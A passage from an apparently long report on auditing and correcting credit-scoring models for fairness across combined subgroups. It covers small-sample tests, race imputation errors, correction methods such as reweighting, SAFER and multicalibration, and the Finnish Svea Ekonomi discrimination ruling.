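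The researchers tried the method on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small subgroup, a fixed limit of 10 points would have led to a finding of unfairness in about half the splits, while their test produced the same result every time. In a data set on American incomes, the test also detected a gap in a large group that the fixed limit would have missed.

The flat prior can cause false alarms when refusals are rare, because it gives a 90% refusal rate the same initial weight as a 4% one. At the 3.7% refusal rate in the American mortgage study, the test would report a violation if a lender refused one member of a subgroup of five. But at that rate, a group of five would have at least one refusal by chance 17% of the time. The method also allows a prior based on the lender's overall refusal rate, which would reduce the problem.

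In very large groups, the test would instead flag gaps that few people would consider serious, such as one percentage point among 10,000 young parents. An auditor therefore still has to decide how large a gap matters.

### Presuming fairness or unfairness

Ferrara and colleagues presume that a lender treats a subgroup fairly until the data show otherwise. Himmelreich and colleagues call this the optimist's presumption and compare it with a pessimist's presumption of unfairness. They also replace equality between groups with a minimum standard that every group must reach. The optimist fails a model only if the data show that some group is below the standard, while the pessimist passes it only if the data show that every group is above it.

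Suppose the standard is that the model must approve at least 70% of the creditworthy applicants in each subgroup. The ranges in the table extend 1.64 standard errors either side of the observed rate, as Himmelreich and colleagues propose:

| Creditworthy members tested | Share approved | Range | Presuming fairness | Presuming unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 42% to 78% | Pass | Fail |
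| 20 | 80% | 65% to 95% | Pass | Fail |
| 200 | 60% | 54% to 66% | Fail | Fail |
| 200 | 80% | 75% to 85% | Pass | Pass |

With 200 people, the test result depends on the data, but with 20 it depends on what the test presumes. A model that approves 60% of a subgroup's creditworthy members would pass the optimist's test, which presumes the model is fair, until the auditor had tested 65 of them. A model that approves 80% would fail the pessimist's test, which presumes the model is unfair, until the auditor had tested 44.

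An audit that presumes fairness can reward a lender for having little data on a minority, since nobody can then prove a violation, whereas one that presumes unfairness gives the lender a reason to collect more. In experiments on 18 standard data sets, however, Himmelreich and colleagues found that even scores that presumed fairness tended to improve with more data, apparently because the models improved. That result might not hold for a lender that collects data only for the audit and leaves its model unchanged.

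The pessimist's formula also fails in the smallest groups. If a subgroup has only one creditworthy member and the lender approves that person, the estimated standard error is zero and the subgroup passes with a perfect score. A Bayesian range like that of Ferrara and colleagues would avoid this mistake.

The better presumption depends on how the result will be used. A court that may penalise a lender has reason to presume fairness, although this can leave small groups without a remedy, as it did for the plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. A bank deciding whether to use a new model risks harming people who cannot easily prove the harm, so it has more reason to demand evidence of fairness first. Either could also report a subgroup as undetermined, which is more informative than a pass or fail that depends only on the presumption.

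### Correcting for many tests

Kim and colleagues made 40 comparisons between subgroups. If the model had treated every subgroup alike and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two of the 40 would have failed. With 2,592 tests, about 130 would fail.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests, a gap then has to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Of the six Spanish failures, only the one for young borrowers with three or more children doesn't meet this requirement. For 2,592 tests, the requirement rises to about 4.3 standard errors, and the number of people needed to detect a 10-point gap rises from 160 to more than 500. Adding attributes to an audit therefore makes the subgroups smaller while increasing the number of people each one needs.

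Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a less conservative correction than the Bonferroni method, which ignores the overlap between groups. A chance result for young mothers, for example, also affects the results for young people and for mothers. Cherian and Candès resample the test data many times. In each resample, they measure how far each group's gap moves from its original value, adjust for group size and record the largest movement. They use the 95th percentile of these largest movements to set the margins of error for all the groups. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every group's true gap falls within its margin of error.

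An auditor needs this strict guarantee to certify that a model treats groups acceptably, because one false certificate could leave a harmful model in use. For flagging groups for closer review, Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee that limits the expected share of wrong flags. If the limit is 10% and the audit flags 20 groups, one would expect at most about two wrong flags.

Cherian and Candès used the second method on the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, checking about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. The method flagged a group if the data showed that its members who did not reoffend were wrongly classed as high risk at least 5 percentage points more often than the average. This minimum gap keeps the method from flagging trivial differences in large groups. It flagged young Black defendants and nearly every other group under 25. When they tested precision, the measure COMPAS's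 developer preferred, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. A comparison by race alone would not have shown either pattern.

The correction has to cover every group the auditor looked at, including those left out of the final report. If the auditor tries several age cut-offs and reports the one with the widest gap, the correction has to cover all of them too. Software by Matilla and colleagues searches for the worst-treated subgroup. This is useful for finding subgroups that may be treated unfairly, but among billions of candidates some will look bad by chance. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the data, finding suspicious subgroups in one part and testing them in the other. This works for subgroups of several hundred people but leaves very few people to test in a subgroup of 11.

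### When the lender does not know who belongs to a group

All these tests require the lender to know its applicants' attributes. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that American lenders are generally not allowed to collect race or ethnicity for loans other than mortgages. Auditors and regulators often infer it instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people who share a surname with data on where people of each race live.

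Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Hispanic and 40% are white. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the country's Hispanic people and three in 10,000 of its white people live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Hispanic is then 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3), or about 33%.

Inferring race from surnames produces more errors for some subgroups than for others. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared inferred race with the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters in six US states. A version of the method that also uses first names correctly classified 79.0% of Hispanic women and 85.8% of Hispanic men, and 55.2% of Asian women and 64.8% of Asian men. The gap between Hispanic women and men was 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50.

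Marriage explains much of this, because many women take their husband's surname. Dasanaike studied women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. The method correctly classified only 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women. When Dasanaike used their earlier surnames, the figures rose to 50.6% and 40.1%. A lender that used this method to audit its treatment of married Hispanic women would count many of those with white husbands as white.

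Errors also vary with income. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), a study of North Carolina voters, found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65% in the richest, but found no such pattern when a language model did the classifying. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a smaller improvement, with the relationship between income and error nearly halved for Black voters across three states. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), much of the problem comes from surnames missing from the census list, for which BISG falls back on an uninformative guess. All these studies used data on voters, and loan applicants may differ.

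Random errors in labelling make gaps look smaller. If the people with wrong labels are typical of their true groups, the measured gap is:

true gap × (1 − share wrongly labelled in one group − share wrongly labelled in the other)

Suppose the true approval gap between white and Hispanic applicants is 20 points for both men and women. Among men, 15% of those labelled Hispanic are white and 3% of those labelled white are Hispanic, so the measured gap is 16.4 points. Among women, those shares are 30% and 5%, so the measured gap is 13 points. An audit would report an interaction between ethnicity and sex that does not exist. Labelling errors could hide a real interaction in the same way.

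If the wrongly labelled people are atypical, the gap can also look larger. For instance, if the method labels well-off Black applicants as white, the people it still labels Black will be poorer on average and probably have a lower approval rate. Xin and colleagues found that errors related to local income and racial make-up could shrink or inflate measured gaps.

In *ℓBISG* (2026), using each person's racial probabilities instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group reduced the average error in estimates of racial composition from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. But *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the usual estimates of gaps based on these probabilities are still biased if race is related to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. Its proposed correction assumes that surnames have no separate link to the outcome, but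 Dasanaike finds that this is false for women who married someone of another race.

Lenders may have no comparable data from which to infer other attributes. A surname may suggest foreign ancestry, but it does not show citizenship, date of arrival, or whether someone has children. The most reliable remedy is to ask a sample of applicants, with their consent, and keep the answers away from the people and models that make loan decisions. This method can also produce errors, because applicants who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse.

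### Who chooses the attributes?

No lender can test every combination. The attributes that the law protects are a natural place to start, but they can leave out the ones that matter most. Kim and colleagues included single parenthood and number of children because research in other fields had linked them to financial hardship and to discrimination in renting and employment. If they had examined only gender, age and marital status, they would have found only one of their six failures, the one for young married borrowers.

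Socioeconomic class is harder to include because it has no single definition. Income, education, parents' occupation and neighbourhood each divide applicants differently. Income also helps predict repayment, so unequal approval rates between income groups are not surprising. A lender can still test whether its model refuses creditworthy applicants more often when their incomes are low, and whether the difference is wider among single parents.

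Evidence of discrimination elsewhere can reasonably guide which combinations to test first. Himmelreich and colleagues mention discrimination against Hungarian Roma in housing and against French people of Maghrebi origin in employment. How credit models work suggests other combinations, such as young immigrants, whose credit records are short both because they are young and because they moved from another country. If the lender publishes its list before looking at the results, it cannot quietly drop the combinations that turn out badly.

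### The regress towards groups of one

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that any choice of groups to test faces a dilemma. If fairness requires equal results for every combination of attributes, there is always another attribute to add. *Unfairness in AI* (2022), a summary of the argument on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says the splitting continues until only individuals are left. If the auditor stops earlier, the choice of groups is arbitrary and could hide unfairness, as in fairness gerrymandering.

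Statistical fairness loses its meaning when groups are subdivided until each contains only one person. The true positive rate for a group of one creditworthy person is either 0 or 100%, so equal rates across all such groups would mean that the lender approved every creditworthy person or none of them.

Although the dilemma is real, some stopping points are less arbitrary than others. An auditor can stop subdividing groups when there is too little data to distinguish a serious gap from chance, and can report which subgroups this leaves undetermined. This settles how finely to split the groups, but not which attributes to split them by, and Kong's charge of arbitrariness is stronger there. Publishing the reasons for the choice of attributes and letting affected people challenge it would at least make manipulation harder.

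People in very small subgroups need another kind of protection. A lender cannot estimate a reliable error rate for 11 applicants, but its staff can read the 11 files and check whether the refusals make sense. To get a larger sample, lenders could pool their records or combine several years of their own. Statistical models can also use data from similar subgroups, but this pulls each estimate towards what the separate attributes would predict, so it may hide the interaction the auditor is looking for.

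### Do fine subgroups miss the causes of disadvantage?

Kong's more basic objection is that fairness research studies the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, when intersectionality is about the intersection of forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism. Kong considers equal results across subgroups fair only in a weak sense. Fairness in the strong sense would require AI systems to help challenge the oppression itself. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, a review of AI fairness research, cites Kong's observation that papers often reduce intersectionality to fairness between subgroups. Hoffmann (2019) similarly argues in *Where fairness fails* that work on data and discrimination focuses too much on individual bad actors, on disadvantage along one axis at a time, and on a narrow set of goods.

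In credit, the objection is that an audit can show that a model refuses too many young single parents without examining why they have so little money. Closing the gap in approval rates would not change their childcare costs, insecure work or low pay. An audit of approvals also doesn't measure whether the loans are good for the people who get them.

One reply is that a lender can change its model much more easily than the labour market, and correcting the model helps wrongly refused applicants even if nothing else improves. Subgroup figures can also help reveal structural causes of disadvantage, as the hiring figures for Black women did with the seniority rule in *DeGraffenreid*.

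These replies defend subgroup tests as one source of evidence, which Kong and Hoffmann could accept. The disagreement is about whether a lender that passes the tests should be called fair. Passing a well-designed set of tests is good evidence of fairness if fairness concerns only how a model treats the people who apply. But if it also concerns why some applicants have so little and what the loans do to them, the lender would have to examine prices, loan terms and the effects of borrowing, which it could not do by splitting applicants into finer groups.

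## Which methods make a credit model fairer across combinations, and at what cost?

A lender that finds a gap like the Spanish one can change the loan data its model learns from, the training objective, or the way it turns scores into decisions. Most tests of these methods use little credit data, and that data is old. The German Credit data set, with 1,000 loans, has been public since 1994, and the Taiwanese data set, with 30,000 credit card clients, comes from a 2009 study. The other common data sets cover subjects such as income, reoffending and health care, so results on them may not apply to lending.

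### Correcting one attribute can worsen another

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison, tested 11 correction methods on five data sets with two sensitive attributes each. Correcting a model for one attribute made it less fair on the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average. Each scenario was one combination of data set, corrected attribute, type of model and fairness measure.

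The 57.5% figure counts any deterioration, however small. A method with no effect on the second attribute would score about 50% by chance, so the excess is only about 7.5 percentage points. Deterioration was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of scenarios, ranging from 1.7% to 69.2% depending on the method.

The Taiwanese data, the only credit data in the study, gave the worst results. Correcting for sex made the model less fair by age in 84.1% of scenarios, and correcting for age made it less fair by sex in 76.5%. These counts include small changes. Chen and colleagues also list default as the favourable outcome in these data. This doesn't affect the size of a gap in approval rates, but their measure of equal opportunity would compare clients who default instead of clients who repay. Under this labelling, a method that gives a disadvantaged group more favourable outcomes would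 predict more defaults for it.

Reject option classification can widen the age gap when it corrects for sex. It changes only the decisions closest to the cut-off, approving women who narrowly missed and refusing men who narrowly passed. If most of those women are over 25 and most of those men are younger, the correction moves approvals from younger to older applicants, which widens the age gap.

Chen and colleagues found less harm to the second attribute when the two disadvantaged groups overlapped more. This makes sense, since helping one group then also helps the other. But the evidence is limited, because the correlations between attributes came from only five data sets and were all close to zero (−0.07 to 0.10).

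Some newer methods do less harm to fairness on the attributes they don't correct for. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that several of them increased bias on the uncorrected attribute by no more than 5%, much less than two methods that create artificial training records. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 21% improvement in fairness by age worsened fairness on another attribute by less than 2%. The harm can therefore be limited, but a lender that corrects for one attribute still has to measure the others.

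Correcting for one attribute and then another does not solve the problem, because the second correction can undo the first. For example, reweighting the training data to balance it by age will generally unbalance it by sex.

### Correcting for several attributes at once

Chen and colleagues also corrected for both attributes together and measured the largest gap in average odds between any two of the four resulting subgroups. The table shows seven of the 11 methods. Its last two columns are average changes across the five data sets, in percentage points.

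| Method | How it works | Scenarios with large harm to the other attribute, correcting for one | Change in largest subgroup gap, correcting for both | Change in accuracy, correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives some training records more weight | 2.5% | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial training records and removes ambiguous ones | 63.3% | −2.8 | −4.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model so that its predictions do not reveal the attributes | 40.0% | +3.2 | 0.0 |
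| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness | 4.2% | −4.2 | −0.3 |
| FairMask | Replaces recorded attributes with values predicted from other data | 18.3% | −5.0 | −0.3 |
| Equalised odds processing | Changes some finished decisions to equalise error rates | 3.3% | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions close to the cut-off | 68.3% | +8.5 | −5.1 |

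FairMask reduced the largest gap the most, by about a third. Reweighting reduced it somewhat less but barely lowered accuracy. Two of the methods widened the gap they were supposed to close, so applying a well-known fairness method is no evidence that subgroups are better off.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much fairness methods worsen a model's predictions. In the Taiwanese data, a model that predicted no defaults would be right 78% of the time. The F1 score used in the study gives the rarer outcome as much weight as the common one. It fell by 0.8% on average when the methods corrected for one attribute and by 1.7% when they corrected for two, while accuracy fell by similar amounts in both cases (2.1% and 2.4%).

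Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a crude alternative, which replaces a growing share of the model's decisions with the more common outcome. This closes gaps by making the model worse for everyone. The 11 methods beat this trade-off in only 52% of cases on average, but MAAT, FairMask and reweighting did so in 77% to 81%.

### Reweighting and resampling the loans

Reweighting changes how much each past loan counts in training. The usual weight is:

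weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the Spanish data, 743 of the 1,431 young borrowers with one or two children repaid their loans, a rate of 51.9%, compared with 64.5% for all borrowers. The formula gives each repaid loan in this subgroup a weight of 1.24 and each of the 688 defaults a weight of 0.74. This raises the subgroup's weighted repayment rate to 64.5%, the same as everyone else's, so the weighted data no longer give the model a basis for scoring young parents lower as a group.

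The weights remove the difference in repayment from the data whether or not that difference is real. If young parents do repay less often, and the model can recognise them from its other inputs, its estimates for them will be about 13 points too high. Reweighting therefore suits a lender that thinks its records misrepresent a subgroup, but a lender that trusts its records would be choosing to accept more defaults by using it.

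Resampling pursues the same aim by adding and removing records. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a novel fair-loan-predictor through a multi-sensitive debiasing pipeline*, applied a method called DualFair to American mortgage applications under HMDA. They used three categories each of race, sex and ethnicity, including a "joint" category for applicants who differ from their co-applicant, which gave 27 subgroups. DualFair works in these steps:

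1. Split the applications into the 27 subgroups and count the approvals and refusals in each.
2. Take the median of these counts and bring every subgroup's approvals and refusals to that number, by deleting records or by creating artificial ones that resemble real neighbours.
3. Train a model on the balanced data and test each record with all 27 combinations of race, sex and ethnicity. If the prediction changes, delete the record.

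Singh and colleagues measured unfairness as the share of test applications for which switching race, sex or ethnicity changed the prediction. Nationwide, this share fell from 2.0% to 0.6%, while accuracy fell from 98% to 97%. The model approved 94% of the applicants whom lenders had approved, down from 98%. Unfairness also fell in four of the six states tested separately, but rose from 0.6% to 1.1% in Illinois and from 1.8% to 2.6% in Washington.

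These results are weak evidence about fair lending. The model predicts what lenders decided, not who repaid, so it can learn their prejudices and still count as accurate. The researchers altered the test data as well as the training data, so the "before" and "after" figures are hard to compare. Any model without race, sex and ethnicity among its inputs would get the best possible score on their measure, zero, however strongly it relied on proxies. The 98% accuracy is also suspiciously high for mortgage decisions, and some fields, such as the interest rate, may have revealed whether the lender had approved the loan.

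Balancing very small subgroups can also make a model learn the peculiarities of a few people as if they were typical. In the Spanish data, only 16 young borrowers with three or more children repaid. If a lender balanced the data in this way by age and number of children, it would generate several thousand artificial borrowers from those 16 people.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Methods that act during training change the model's objective and leave the records as they are. Kearns and colleagues set this up as a game in which a learner proposes a model and an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest gap, weighted by the subgroup's size. The learner then trains a new model with a penalty for that gap, and the auditor searches again. In the practical version, each player responds to the average of the other's past choices, which keeps the learner from reducing one subgroup's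 gap while letting the previous one's grow back.

Adding a bonus for approving members of a group lowers that group's cut-off. Suppose the lender again earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default, and the auditor has singled out young parents. If the learner counts a €50 bonus for each young parent it approves, a loan with repayment probability p is worth 100p − 400(1 − p) + 50. This is positive when p is above 0.7, so the cut-off for young parents falls from 80% to 70%. If the model cannot use age or parenthood, the bonus goes to applicants whose other data resemble those of young parents, so some young parents will miss out and some other applicants will benefit.

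The game produces a mixture of many models. A lender that used the mixture as intended would draw a model at random for each applicant, so two people with identical applications could get different decisions, which would be hard to explain to the one who was refused.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on data about communities and crime. It approximately equalised false positive rates across every group that a points rule on 18 protected attributes could define, and the models still had some predictive value. The method's weakness is that its auditor can miss a group, in which case the game stops too early. The researchers prove that no fast method can be expected to find the worst-treated group every time, so their auditor uses regression as a shortcut.

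### Adding constraints only where they are needed

Němeček and colleagues replace the shortcut with mixed-integer optimisation, which can prove that no subgroup is treated worse than the one it finds. On American census data, it found larger gaps than the auditing method of Kearns and colleagues, so an auditor using the older method could judge an unfair model to be fair.

An optimiser cannot handle a separate constraint for each of 56 million subgroups, so Němeček and colleagues start with no subgroup constraints. Whenever the optimiser finds a promising model, the method searches for a subgroup whose gap exceeds the limit. If it finds one, it adds a constraint for that subgroup alone and continues. Few constraints are needed, because fixing the worst subgroups usually brings the others within the limit. The data set with 56 million possible subgroups needed about ten on average, and no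 run needed more than 47.

The method kept almost exactly to the limit on the 10,000 people used for training. On new people it often exceeded the limit, though mostly by less than half of it. Němeček and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as modest, and negligible on some data sets. The models were simple enough to read, which helps a lender that has to explain refusals. However, the researchers allowed four hours of computing for each model and did not test the method on credit data.

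The constraints use the size-weighted measure, so the smallest subgroups never trigger one. At the usual limit of 0.01, the method would not correct the young parents' 20-point shortfall in the earlier example.

### SAFER: penalising only gaps that chance cannot explain

A method that gives small subgroups full weight has the opposite weakness, because it also adjusts the model to close gaps that are only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* introduced SAFER, which is designed to avoid both errors.

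It relies on a measure called significant excess, which is the distance between zero and the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For young married Spanish borrowers, the gap was −0.151 and the interval ran from −0.22 to −0.08, so the significant excess is 0.08. For young borrowers with three or more children, the gap was almost as wide, at −0.144, but the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.13, so the significant excess is zero.

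During training, SAFER adds a penalty to the model's prediction error:

penalty ≈ λ × average over subgroups of max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error)

The lender chooses λ, which sets the weight given to fairness relative to accuracy. The real formula smooths the abrupt changes so that standard training methods work, and it uses an uncertainty estimate that is more stable for tiny subgroups. It also includes a small penalty on every gap, because otherwise training tends to stall as gaps approach the threshold.

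The researchers tested SAFER on both common credit data sets and compared it with a penalty that ignores chance. They measured unfairness by gaps in equal opportunity. They measured prediction error by log loss, which rises sharply with confident mistakes and equals 0.693 for a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%. For each method, the table shows the most accurate version that at least halved the original mean significant excess.

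| | German Credit | Taiwanese clients |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 500 | 15,000 |
| Subgroups in the training data | about 32 | about 285 |
| Mean significant excess, no correction | 0.0013 | 0.0060 |
| Mean significant excess, SAFER | 0.0006 | 0.0021 |
| Mean significant excess, ordinary penalty | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| Log loss, SAFER | 0.535 | 0.448 |
| Log loss, ordinary penalty | 0.536 | 0.453 |

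The German data had almost nothing to correct, and the two methods did equally well. Removing the allowance for chance from SAFER and setting λ high raised log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69. With the allowance, log loss stayed at about 0.53. Without it, the model became nearly useless for the sake of reducing gaps that may not have existed.

In the Taiwanese data, SAFER removed about two-thirds of the significant excess and predicted slightly better than the alternative. The average excess was small before SAFER was applied, at 0.6 percentage points. The positive outcome in this test seems to be default, so the measure compares how often the model correctly identifies clients who will default. It does not show whether SAFER reduced wrongful refusals of creditworthy clients, the harm at issue in the Spanish study.

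The results were clearer on artificial data with known gaps. In subgroups with only about six relevant members, the ordinary penalty narrowed gaps by 9.0 percentage points on the training data but by only 3.7 on new data, a sign that it was fitting noise. At a similar log loss, SAFER narrowed them by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 on new data.

This caution can leave real gaps in small subgroups uncorrected. When the researchers planted a true gap of 15 points, the statistical test behind SAFER detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five relevant members and 95% when it had 120. SAFER thus builds a presumption of fairness into the model, which is convenient for lenders, and its developers work for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The developers recommend treating subgroups without a confirmed gap as unresolved, collecting more data on them, and examining the decision process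 directly where there is reason to suspect harm.

### Separate cut-offs for subgroups

The simplest correction after training is to give a disadvantaged subgroup a lower cut-off. In the example of 10,000 applicants, raising young parents' approval rate from 45% to 65% means approving 20 more of them, the ones who came closest to qualifying. If each has a 75% chance of repaying, the lender loses an average of €25 per loan, or €500 in total. If each has a 60% chance, the total loss is €2,000. If 90% of the other 6,435 borrowers repay, the lender makes a profit of about €322,000 on them, so the correction costs between 0.2% and 0.6% of that profit.

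Separate cut-offs are less attractive when they apply to large groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, lowered the cut-off for the disadvantaged group until its approval rate matched the other group's. This was less accurate than MirrorFair, a recent method that combines predictions from two models, in 24 of 32 tests, and it was never more accurate. The five data sets came from several fields, and only one was about credit risk.

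To use this method, a lender must also know each applicant's subgroup when making the decision, which the law may not allow. With hundreds of subgroups, most cut-offs would be based on only a few past loans, so a few defaults in one subgroup could raise the cut-off for everyone in it.

### Multicalibration by repeated correction

Multicalibration corrects predictions instead of cut-offs. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looks for a group of people with similar predictions whose actual repayment rate differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance. It moves that group's predictions towards the actual rate and repeats the search until it finds no such group.

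The earlier example of 2,800 applicants, all with a predicted repayment rate of 75%, shows one round. With a tolerance of two points, the search finds the 100 young parents, 90% of whom repay. The algorithm raises their predictions by 15 points to 90%. The search then checks the remaining 2,700 people, who still have predictions of 75%:

| | Applicants | Actual repayment rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
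| 25 or over, no children | 900 | 76.7% | 1.7 points |
| 25 or over, with children | 900 | 73.3% | 1.7 points |
| Under 25, no children | 900 | 73.3% | 1.7 points |

All three errors are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. With a tolerance of one point, it would also correct these subgroups.

Each round also makes the model more accurate on the data used for the correction. Moving a group's predictions to its true rate reduces the total squared error by the size of the group times the square of the correction. For the young parents, that is 100 × 0.15², or 2.25. Since squared error cannot fall below zero, the process must end. Unlike most fairness methods, multicalibration therefore improves fairness and accuracy together, at least when the groups are large enough for their measured rates to be reliable.

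By the same reasoning, multicalibration adds nothing if a model already has the lowest squared error that any such adjustment could achieve, because there is no group left to correct. A flexible model trained on plenty of data is often close to this point, since it already captures the interactions that the algorithm would search for. A simple scorecard gains more: in the two invented cases earlier, multicalibration would correct both of its errors about young parents, so the lender would refuse them all in the first case and approve them all in the second.

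For the Spanish lender, the benefit could be small. If its model scored young parents lower because they actually repaid less often, the predictions may already have been right on average, and multicalibration would leave the gap in error rates unchanged.

### Who bears the cost

Fairness corrections can cost the lender money, prevent other applicants from getting loans, or both. Kozodoi and colleagues measured the effect on lenders' profits across seven credit data sets and concluded that a moderate reduction in unfairness was relatively cheap. They corrected only for age, so the cost of fairness across combinations may differ.

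The worry about other applicants is levelling down, or closing gaps without helping anyone. Earlier studies found this in models that process images and text. Chen and colleagues checked whether it also happens with data in tables, the kind lenders use. They applied seven methods to 12 tasks with two sensitive attributes each, including German credit by sex and age, and counted statistically significant changes in 84 tests:

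| | Approval rate rose | Approval rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Most favoured subgroup | 15 | 41 |
| Least favoured subgroup | 57 | 4 |

The least favoured subgroup usually gained, so this was mostly redistribution rather than levelling down. The approval rate for creditworthy members of that subgroup rose in 43 tests and fell in four.

Small subgroups are hard to measure, but when the number of loans is fixed, raising their approval rate has little effect on other applicants. Giving 20 more loans to the 100 young parents raises their approval rate by 20 percentage points and lowers that of the other 9,900 applicants by only 0.2 points. If the disadvantaged group made up half of all applicants, the other half's approval rate would fall by as many points as the group's rose.

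Chen and colleagues also tried applying MirrorFair only to the two least favoured subgroups. The overall approval rate then rose by 8.1 points instead of 6.4. Accuracy was about the same, but in four of the 12 tasks a smaller share of those approved deserved approval. This would mean more defaults for lenders and, for some borrowers, a debt they could not repay. The gaps between subgroups also remained wider than when the method applied to everyone, but this left nobody worse off, so a gap alone is a poor measure of people's interests.

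### Using gender openly

Another approach is to give the model a sensitive attribute so that it can use the other inputs correctly. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men have had a recent career break. The women mostly took parental leave, and 86% of them would repay. The men mostly lost their jobs, and 70% would repay. A model without gender as an input predicts a 78% chance of repayment for everyone, so a lender with an 80% cut-off refuses all 1,000. A model that uses gender predicts 86% for the women, so the lender approves all 500 and earns €15,000.

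The women gain without the lender lowering its standards, but the model now uses gender as a proxy for the reason for the break. If 50 of the men also took parental leave and repay as reliably as the women, the lender still refuses them. Němeček and colleagues warn that fairness corrections in general can have this effect. When caregiving is the real cause of a gap and the data do not record it, equalising by gender can disadvantage men who are caregivers. The proxy can also fail among women. If 100 of the 500 women were single mothers with a repayment rate of 76%, the model would approve them because of the other women's repayment record, and nearly a quarter would default. The lender would serve all of these applicants better by asking why they stopped working than by using their gender.

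In an audit of real loans by Coots and colleagues, adding race and gender to the model would have raised approvals for women but lowered them for Black borrowers, so the net effect on Black women is uncertain.

### Searching for an equally accurate but fairer model

A lender may be able to make its model fairer without a special fairness method by training many versions, discarding those that are clearly less accurate than the best, and choosing the one with the smallest subgroup gaps. This can work because many models predict repayment about equally well, and some will treat subgroups more evenly than others, as Hurlin and colleagues found when they varied the settings.

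SAFER includes a small search of this kind. It saves versions of the model during training, keeps those whose prediction error is close to the lowest, and picks the one with the best combined score for error and fairness. The comparison by Chen and colleagues also suggests that better alternatives are often available. Reweighting improved both subgroup fairness and predictive performance in 40% of cases, and FairMask did so in 34%.

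When a lender searches through many models, the one that scores best may look fair only by chance. In the Spanish test set, the estimated standard error of the gap for young borrowers with one or two children was about 0.02. Suppose a lender trained 100 models that all had a true gap of −0.14. If their measurement errors were independent, the best of them would appear to have a gap of about −0.09 and would pass the study's limit of 0.10. Models trained on the same loans tend to make similar errors, so the apparent improvement would usually be smaller, but the lender should still confirm the chosen model's results on loans not used in the search.

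The search can also include the choice of data. Adding bank transaction data improved the Spanish lender's predictions and single-attribute fairness without any fairness method. The lender could run the subgroup tests on the models with and without these data to find out whether young parents also benefited.

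## Does the law recognise combined discrimination in credit?

In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who was buying building materials online. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish as his first language and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. He had no record of missed payments, and the lender did not check his income. In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that the refusal was discriminatory. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who brought the case, described the ruling as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, according to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies.

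### A score based on sex, language, age and address

The lender bought its scores from another company. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the system gave each group points according to how common poor credit records were in it. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or his first language had been Swedish.

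Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. Discrimination is direct when someone is treated worse because of the attribute itself, and multiple when more than one attribute is involved. The tribunal objected that the lender, Svea Ekonomi, had judged the man by statistics about other people without assessing his own finances. It banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the lender did not comply. The Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset reported that the lender had six months to comply. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal, but it never did.

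In a separate case, Finland's data protection authority ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to explain the logic of its automated decisions to an applicant who had complained (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*).

The ruling is a weaker precedent for combined claims than it may seem. Changing either the man's sex or his language would have reversed the decision, so a claim based on either attribute alone could have succeeded. Suppose instead that he had scored 42 when he needed 50, and being a woman and being a Swedish speaker were each worth 5 points. Changing one attribute would have raised his score only to 47. A court that considered sex and language separately could conclude that neither had caused the refusal, even though changing both would have reversed it.

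The score also used the attributes as inputs. Models that leave them out, like the Spanish one, raise the harder question of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

Finnish law does not explicitly mention combined claims, but HelpAge International, a charity for older people, reports that the government considers intersectional discrimination illegal. The *Non-discrimination Act* (2014), in the Finnish Ministry of Justice's translation, leaves gender to a different law, so the tribunal had to apply two laws to one refusal.

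### What American law protects

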